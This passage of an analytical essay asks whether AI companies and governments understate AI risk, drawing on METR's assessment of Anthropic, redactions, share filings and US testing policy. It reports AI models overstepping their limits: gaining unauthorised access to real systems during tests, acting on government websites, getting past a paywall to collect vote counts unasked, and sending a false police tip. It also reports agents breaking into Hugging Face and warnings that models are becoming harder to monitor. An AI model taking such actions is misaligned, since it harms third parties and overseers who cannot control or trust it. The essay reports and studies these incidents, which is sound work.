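Anthropic's previous report, from February, had a different weakness. METR (2026) agreed with its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that its evidence did not establish this. Anthropic relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and counted one missing answer as a "no" in the summary. This looks more like careless analysis than an attempt to mislead, since Anthropic gave METR extra material to check.

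Even an accurate "twice as fast" may mislead people about how much faster researchers are working. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. Computing power has not been growing any faster than before, so Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, estimates that the methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

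Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, so their agreement with Cotra's estimate may be partly luck.

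### Risk reports and share filings

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Just under two, and plausibly above it |
| Early November | Share filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
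| 5 November | METR's two reports | About twice as fast by October, with the threshold plausibly crossed in July |
| 10 November | Amended share filing | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

In its risk reports, Anthropic rates each danger and publishes some of its reasoning for the rating. American law requires companies to list risk factors in their share filings, and they tend to include almost anything that could go wrong, usually without saying how likely it is. An investor who reads dozens of these warnings may have trouble telling the serious ones from the remote ones.

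The penalty a company faces for leaving something out also depends on the document. In *Macquarie*, the case about the fuel-storage company, the Supreme Court noted that the law on share registration statements punishes a company for omitting facts it was required to include, while the anti-fraud rule at issue does not. Executives therefore face more legal risk from an omission in a registration statement than from one in a risk report, although California's SB 53 now also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

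Saying that something "may" happen can mislead if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Google's parent company, which had described security failures as a possibility in its filings after finding one. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. If so, "may imminently meet" was out of date.

In the amended filing four days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. This doesn't show that the company expected the same thing in August. Three more months of progress, METR's findings or caution from Anthropic's lawyers could each explain the change. Dated internal forecasts would help settle what the company expected in August, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's evidence on forecasts.

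### When companies report incidents

To judge whether a company concealed an incident, we need to know when it found out. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safeguard against misuse for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This was a clear case of error rather than concealment, because the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its internal estimate and public account of the risk were both too favourable during those months.

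On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a report two weeks later, Anthropic cited recent incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the report revealed an internal model that seemed more powerful than any the company sold.

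Anthropic was more reassuring in September, when it assessed the July incidents. It called the models' actions misaligned but said such behaviour was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. On 9 October it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

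According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic has also confirmed that Claude got past a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project. Nobody had asked it to, and the company says Claude did not reach individual voter records. This project was much closer to ordinary use than a simulated cyberattack is.

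The later disclosures do not strictly contradict the September statement, which concerned more aggressive behaviour. But the September assessment would have left most readers less worried than they were in October. Whether Anthropic misstated the risk depends on how much its investigators had found by September.

In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police in Philadelphia called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was monitoring its models poorly if it took most of that time to notice the tip, and concealing the incident if it noticed early and said nothing. A company may reasonably want time to look for similar cases before announcing an incident, but that is no reason to delay telling the police, who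 might have wasted time on the tip.

OpenAI's most serious known incident also happened in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By the end of the month OpenAI had disclosed that its models had reached real systems, and it later called the break-in a "warning shot". An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the incident quickly, although it would have been hard to keep quiet because Hugging Face could have disclosed it too.

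California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state has yet to prove this in court. Even if it does, "foreseeable" may mean only that a careful company would have seen the attack coming, which would make OpenAI's failure an error. To show that OpenAI also misled the public, the state would need evidence such as an internal warning about the safeguards that came before OpenAI publicly said they were adequate.

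### Would publication help rivals?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of the argument that a company must withhold some findings because they would speed up its competitors. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

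Part of the evidence came from a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers can't check this evidence, which Anthropic said it withheld because the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

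Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than Johnson's fear of provoking Moscow and Beijing, because rival companies can't see its training records the way North Vietnam could see American troops arriving. And if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make the danger worse.

The argument justifies redacting methods better than results, though. If a redacted paragraph explains how a new training technique cut costs by 40%, a rival could copy the technique. If it gives only three separate estimates of the acceleration, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4, a rival would learn little from it, while the public would learn a lot. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because competitors can learn even from a bare result that an approach is worth trying.

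According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks might well help a competitor, but it is less clear that all the measures would. The argument for withholding material is weakest for the private August report's remark that a factor above two seemed plausible, since nobody could have used it to build anything.

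Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial interest in secrecy. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were both commercially sensitive and useful to labs that wanted to go faster. Either reason would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

METR could freely publish its main findings, which were more alarming than Anthropic's August report, but the redactions removed much of the evidence for them, which makes them easier to dismiss. For example, when METR included models from every developer in the benchmark analysis, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, and a sceptic who sees only the public data could reasonably prefer that figure. METR says readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,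 so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

METR's independence matters more when readers have to trust METR. It takes no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

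The argument about rivals does not explain one of Anthropic's decisions well. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rough percentage for safety would be of little use to a competitor. Anthropic may have had a mundane reason, such as the work of assembling the data, and there is no evidence that the answer was embarrassing. But as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of the prosecutor, a company that chooses what gets studied can influence the public even if every published finding is honest.

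Companies have redacted far less on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and almost nothing the companies withheld was important to its conclusions. The report dealt with the risk of AI agents operating inside the companies without permission, a subject that probably involves fewer trade secrets than the speed of research.

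A company's right to veto a review is worse for readers than heavy redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but if it had used the veto, the public might never have known there was a review. In November, METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and roughly what kind.

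Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. Members of Congress don't compete with Anthropic, so the argument about rivals is no reason to withhold the evidence from Congress, provided its members can keep it confidential.

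## What governments tell the public about AI risk

Governments also have information about AI that the public lacks. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can give officials access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other outside partners receive it. Officials who test a model early may learn about dangers that the company has not disclosed, and they have their own reasons to understate or exaggerate them.

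### What a government gains either way

Trump's reasons to play down AI risk are mostly economic and personal. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists a race with China that America is winning, a boom in building data centres and chip factories, and a rising stock market, and adds that Trump has come to see all this as his own boom. Warnings can quickly threaten that boom, and RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that alarm about AI sent share prices down in September.

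Leaders may also want to avoid blame. A president who calls a danger serious has to do something about it, or voters will say he knew and failed to act. Suppose a president with three years left in office dismisses the risk of a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year. He has an 86% chance of leaving office before it happens, and if he does, most voters will remember him as right.

A government can also gain from playing up the danger, because a serious danger justifies new powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended two of its models worldwide. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the government had never used this authority for a comparable purpose. Agencies that test AI or defend against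 it can ask for bigger budgets, and worried voters may reward a leader who seems to be protecting them.

Officials in the same government face different incentives when they describe risks. An intelligence agency that fails to warn of an attack can expect an inquiry, while few people remember its warnings about attacks that never came. Security officials therefore have reason to sound more worried than the president, even when both have the same evidence.

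### From "hand-wringing" to "hoax"

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vance was arguing about priorities. He could have thought that AI was dangerous but that falling behind China was worse, so his remark is poor evidence that he was understating the risk.

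Officials became more cautious in spring 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that many of the ideas the White House was considering had been in the Biden order. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and called this a "sharp change".

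In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI made the country stronger but also brought "new national security considerations". The order dealt mainly with hacking and did not mention the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems.

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down, Trump wrote in one of six social media posts that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). In another he called the fears "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)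 PRESIDENT". The same day he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump's tone then softened. Later that month he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). He was still unwilling to discuss the earlier posts. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) describes him abruptly ending a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about the word "hoax".

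On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

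The November remarks are consistent with each other, since someone can accept light rules and oppose heavy ones. They are harder to reconcile with the September posts' claim of a hoax, because they accept that there are bad elements to manage.

### Did Trump believe it was a hoax?

Whether Trump misstated the risk in September depends on what he believed the risk was at the time. The best evidence would be the briefings he received that summer, any test results that reached him, notes of his meetings, or a private recording like those Bob Woodward made of him discussing Covid-19. None of this is public. Under the Presidential Records Act, people cannot request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office, and he can keep some of them, including confidential advice, closed for up to twelve. If Trump leaves office in January 2029, historians will have to wait until at least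 2034, and perhaps 2041.

For now, outsiders have to rely on what the government did. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reports that officials cited national security when they imposed the June controls. So the administration had treated at least one danger from AI as real three months before Trump dismissed "all other things bad" along with a takeover. Taken literally, his social media post understated the danger of misuse, but it was hyperbolic, and he may have been thinking only about robots.

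Officials can worry about criminals using AI to hack a power station and still sincerely believe that AI will never escape human control. No public document shows what Trump's advisers told him about the risk of an AI takeover. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so he had some of the same evidence as everyone else.

His record gives some reason to think he was sincere. Basu describes him as having favoured faster AI development from the start, and he has dismissed climate change in similar terms for years. But the belief was also convenient for him, and may have had little to do with evidence. He may also have called the danger a hoax without first asking for an estimate of it. By early November the White House was saying that he had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, but this may have been the first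 such study to reach him. If so, he was a little like the power-company head who didn't want to see the report on her dam, though there is no evidence that he turned any warning away.

The change in tone doesn't show whether Trump had knowingly understated the risk either. He may have learned something between September and November, or he may have noticed that voters were worried. He announced the task force a month before the midterm elections, which counts against the idea that he was hiding the danger until after the vote. But if voters were already anxious, taking AI risk seriously was also politically useful.

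### The testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the federal government's main unit for testing AI models, and it used to publish many of its findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

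This is a reasonable concern. If the government announced that a particular model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it would tell criminals which model to use. Security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until someone has fixed it, for the same reason. But as with Anthropic's redactions, the concern is a better reason to withhold details than results. The centre could say that a model had given testers substantial help with a weapon without saying which steps.

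The pause is also harder to justify because of its length. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the new testing arrangements, and the White House said they had met the deadline. The centre was still not publishing in November, three months later.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the security concerns in a letter to the White House on 26 June, but asked officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and so helped American businesses avoid them.

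Budd's example is evidence against the most cynical explanation of the pause, that the government only wanted to make American AI look good, because it would then have kept publishing reports on Chinese models. Rivalry between agencies may explain more. According to Gizmodo's summary, some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

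The centre was also in a poor position to resist. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where he had worked. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July.

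### Reporting to the White House

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the conversations and wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

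Two anonymous former officials are fairly weak evidence, especially if they left on bad terms. Their claim was also modest. They described a request about whom to report to and did not accuse the White House of changing any finding. Some critics fear that the White House could now change findings, or tone down the centre's results to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

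Both groups could be right. Ball and Clifford could warn Johnson about Vietnam in person because they had access to him, and testers with access to Trump might likewise make his private estimate of the risk more accurate. But if the centre published nothing, the public would not benefit, and the gap between what the president knows and what voters hear could even widen. Outsiders would also have no published reports to show them whether the White House had softened a finding.

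### Testing rules that nobody outside can read

Trump's June order set up a classified process, run with the National Security Agency, for measuring how well AI models can hack and deciding which are capable enough for special treatment. It also set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government early access to those models and help choose "trusted partners" to receive them next. The order did not classify this framework.

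On 3 August the White House said the AI framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff went over the framework with the companies the next day. Three sources said there were no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

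Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publicly release an AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

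Secrecy makes more sense for the hacking tests than for the framework. A developer who knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The list of trusted partners may be sensitive too, since spies could use it to work out where to look for unreleased models. But an attacker would gain little from learning which official decides, what happens if officials find a problem, or which law authorizes them to act. The government had also been willing to show the framework to a group of companies, though companies, unlike the public, can agree to keep it confidential.

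On 1 September Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It told the court that state legislators, investors and independent evaluators would soon have to make decisions without knowing the rules. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

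Withholding the framework does not in itself understate a risk, because the framework is a set of procedures, not an estimate of danger. But withholding it could still give people too favourable an impression. Someone who hears that the government examined a model before release may assume that the examination was thorough and that officials could have stopped the release. Under the order, however, companies take part voluntarily, and the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence. Nobody outside the process can judge how thorough the examination is.

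### "Shut up and just build"

AI executives can warn the public themselves, but some officials would prefer that they didn't. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, published on 24 October, Curi (2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026), Curi wrote that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products … safely", and that the founders' talk of digital sentience and global catastrophe was turning a difficult debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic".

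The blunt wording is Curi's summary of what officials and lawmakers want, not of an order they gave. They have a reasonable argument, since legislators may find it harder to agree on ordinary safety rules while people are arguing about extinction. But this is also the argument officials made about fallout and Covid-19, that the public would panic, and it has the same weakness. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it from someone, and in October the government's own testers were not publishing.

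Executives also have reason to take such a wish seriously. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The June export controls showed that officials could take a company's best models off the market within hours. In September Trump accused Amodei by name of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". These events might well lead an executive to say less, though there is no public evidence that any did so because of the October report.

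### Why Britain and China published warnings

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the counterpart of the American testing centre, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The British government had less to lose by publishing this than the American government would have. The strongest models are American, so a warning about them threatens few British companies, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

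The institute also has a professional interest in finding dangers, because the government pays it to do so, and a sceptic could suspect it of exaggerating them. That suspicion is weaker than it would be for a vague warning of catastrophe, because other researchers with access to the models can repeat tests of how well the models can be monitored. The institute also has a reason not to offend AI companies, whose cooperation it needs to study unreleased models.

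In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

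China has several reasons to publish such warnings. Its models trail America's, so a global slowdown would hurt China less than the United States. Warnings can also strengthen its claim to help write international rules and justify tighter state control of AI at home. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out hacking tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

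Self-interest doesn't fully explain the Qiushi essay, though. The journal's main readers are party officials, and a government that only wanted to slow down the Americans would have little reason to tell its own officials that AI could end human life, so the party's leaders may be sincerely worried. But the warning is general and includes nothing about what Chinese companies have found when testing their own models, so it discloses much less than it first appears to.

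All three governments have found it easiest to publish bad news about AI from other countries. The American centre reported on weaknesses in DeepSeek, Chen warned about American models, and the British institute mostly studies American companies' models. These warnings may all be accurate, but the governments lost relatively little by publishing them. A government would give better evidence of candour by regularly publishing bad test results about its own leading companies. The United States has the most to disclose, because it has the strongest companies and early access to their models, but its testing centre stopped publishing in June.

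## Does the Vietnam pattern apply to advanced AI?

AI companies and governments know things about AI that the public doesn't, and both have reasons to play down bad news. The argument that they will behave as Johnson did in 1965 has four premises:

1. Leaders have an internal estimate of the cost or danger that is worse than what the public believes.
2. Their plan needs the public's consent, or at least its tolerance.
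3. Candour would endanger that consent.
4. Exposure will come late or cost the leaders little.

If all four premises are true, we should expect leaders in general to understate the risk, but that doesn't show that any particular leader has done so. The premises fit Johnson well partly because they come from cases like his. Leaders who faced the same temptation and were candid seldom become case studies, so a list of deceptions makes the historical support for the argument look stronger than it is.

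### Looking for a troop requirement

McNamara's figure of 175,000 men made it easy to measure how much Johnson left out. An official responsible for the policy had written the figure down, it covered the next few months, and anyone could later count the soldiers. Several figures about AI might be used in the same way.

The best match is probably the gap between a company's strongest internal model and the strongest one it sells. This gap is a matter of fact rather than forecast, because a company knows when its staff began using a model and how the model scored on tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came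 out. Such delays can be responsible. OpenAI kept its speech generator, Voice Engine, to itself for over a year, and Stix and colleagues praise it for spending the time on safety research.

When AI progress speeds up, the same delay in releasing a model hides more of that progress from the public. Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient each year. A company that holds back its best model for six months is then about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) ahead in efficiency of what the public can see. Stix and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which AI researchers raise the pace to a factor of nine a year. Six months then hides a threefold gain, which previously took a whole year.

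The measured speed-up of AI research is nearly as good a match, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that companies have the data to estimate it. But a speed-up isn't itself a burden on the public, unlike a troop requirement, which showed families how many young men would go to war. Research going twice as fast means only that AI's effects, good or bad, will arrive sooner.

Companies can count incidents too, but a company that looks harder will find more, so a low count may just mean poor monitoring. People can also disagree about what to include, as the CIA and the military did about Viet Cong militias in 1967. A count may also ignore severity, so an agent opening a forbidden file might count the same as one breaking into another company.

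Expected job losses fit the pattern less closely, because AI companies don't control them and outside economists have good data of their own. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16% after adjusting for other factors. Critics reply that Brynjolfsson has confused the effect of ChatGPT with that of other factors, such as interest rates. An executive who privately expects mass unemployment does have an internal estimate, but it is one opinion on a disputed question.

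The Vietnam pattern fits least well for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which is what the public would care about most. No official figure exists, and experts disagree deeply. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It also says that evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and can escape human control, and concluded that it was hard to find a middle ground between the two.

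Nobody can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe the way a general can work out how many battalions he needs to hold a province. A few years without a disaster can't show that the yearly risk is tiny, as was also true of nuclear reactors in 1965. A chief executive could still misstate the probability, for instance by telling friends it is 20% and voters it is 1%. But two executives who give estimates of 20% and 1% may both be sincere.

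### Honest underestimates of AI progress

An official estimate of AI progress that turns out too low is poor evidence of deceit, because almost everyone has made the same mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred.

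| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

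Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He says his early forecasts were too low largely because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

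This makes the record less striking than the number of failed forecasts suggests, because one surprise can explain many of them. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything, since most of them, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

Still, the review shows that an underestimate is only weak evidence of deceit. Suppose 20 of 100 officials would deliberately understate AI progress, and 19 of those 20 give figures that turn out too low. If 64 of the 80 honest officials also give figures that are too low, then 19 of the 83 low figures come from deceivers. Learning that an official's figure was too low therefore raises the chance of deceit from 20% to just 23%. If only half of the honest officials' figures were too low, the chance would rise to 32%.

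Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This is some evidence that they understood the technology better than the public did. But they made these forecasts in public, so they weren't hiding how fast they expected AI to improve. They also had little reason to hide it, since such forecasts appeal to investors. We can therefore learn little from their record on capabilities about whether they are candid about danger.

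### Consent without a vote or a draft

Johnson needed Congress to fund the war, and he needed the draft to supply soldiers. An AI company gets its money from investors and customers, and it hires people who want to work there. If it is content with existing law, it doesn't need legislators to do anything.

This is a large advantage in American politics because bills are easy to block. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills, so a company that wants to avoid regulation needs to persuade only 41.

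Leaders gain little by misleading people about a project that will go ahead anyway. AI companies do not need anyone's vote to proceed, so they have less reason than Johnson did to understate the risk. But their honesty would do little for the public, who would still have no vote on whether the project goes ahead.

AI companies need the public to tolerate their work, because data centres require land, electricity and local permission. Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and that state legislatures introduced around 370 AI measures in the first five months of 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year. Its supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who evidently think politicians could obstruct them.

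Some companies also want new laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, after an advertising campaign for a similar ban failed in December 2025. A company that wants this ban is in a situation much closer to Johnson's, because it needs Congress to act and has a reason to make state rules look unnecessary.

### Would candour change anything?

Most Americans were already worried about AI by mid-2026. In a poll that Ferguson cites, two-thirds were concerned about its rapid development and 76% thought it needed regulation. Among Trump voters, 60% were worried and almost 80% wanted more regulation. Even among 18- to 29-year-olds, who were less likely than older people to think AI was moving too fast, two-thirds preferred a slower pace.

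Candour could still hurt AI companies, even though development has continued despite all this worry. People's worry may be too vague to influence how they vote yet, and a specific disclosure could give them something to demand. The Atomic Energy Commission feared the same effect with its nuclear tests in 1953. The polls can't settle whether candour would hurt companies, because they measure how many people want slower progress but not what they would give up for it.

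Some company leaders have been very frank. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Johnson never said anything so alarming about the Vietnam War. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the columnist Olson (2026) wanted Amodei to go further. She highlighted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

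Warnings like Amodei's are the best evidence against applying the Vietnam pattern to AI, because they show that at least one leader thought his company could survive candour about where AI was heading. They are weaker evidence that companies will be candid about the products they sell today. A company that announced a serious flaw in its current model might well lose customers to a rival, which a warning about the whole industry doesn't cause.

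### When punishment comes too late

Outsiders have sometimes corrected AI companies much faster than they corrected Johnson. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report within three months, while the Pentagon Papers appeared six years after his July 1965 decision. A company that makes a modest misstatement therefore risks exposure while its leaders are still in charge.

Punishment may not deter the worst harms, because it works only if someone is left to impose it and the offender can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $20 billion by hiding a 1% chance of an accident that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, which is less than it would gain by hiding the risk. Larger fines wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay them.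 If the accident also destroyed the courts, the expected fine would be zero.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates how hard it would be to undo various steps in AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thinks it would be "almost impossible" to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it. The files for the best openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A company could delete its own copy of a dangerous model but might not be able to prove that no other copies existed.

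Exposure lets the public change course as well as punish leaders. The United States eventually left Vietnam, which couldn't undo the deaths but stopped more Americans from dying there. If Barnett is right, the public could also lose the chance to change course with AI. He adds that people may not know when they have passed the point of no return, so even an honest company might disclose a danger too late.

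AI executives have a personal reason for caution that Johnson lacked. He was in no danger of being drafted, but a global catastrophe would kill executives along with everyone else. This should make them reluctant to take risks they believe are real. It gives them less reason to be candid, because an executive who accepts a 1% chance of disaster for himself can impose the same chance on billions of people without asking them.

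### The case against secret development

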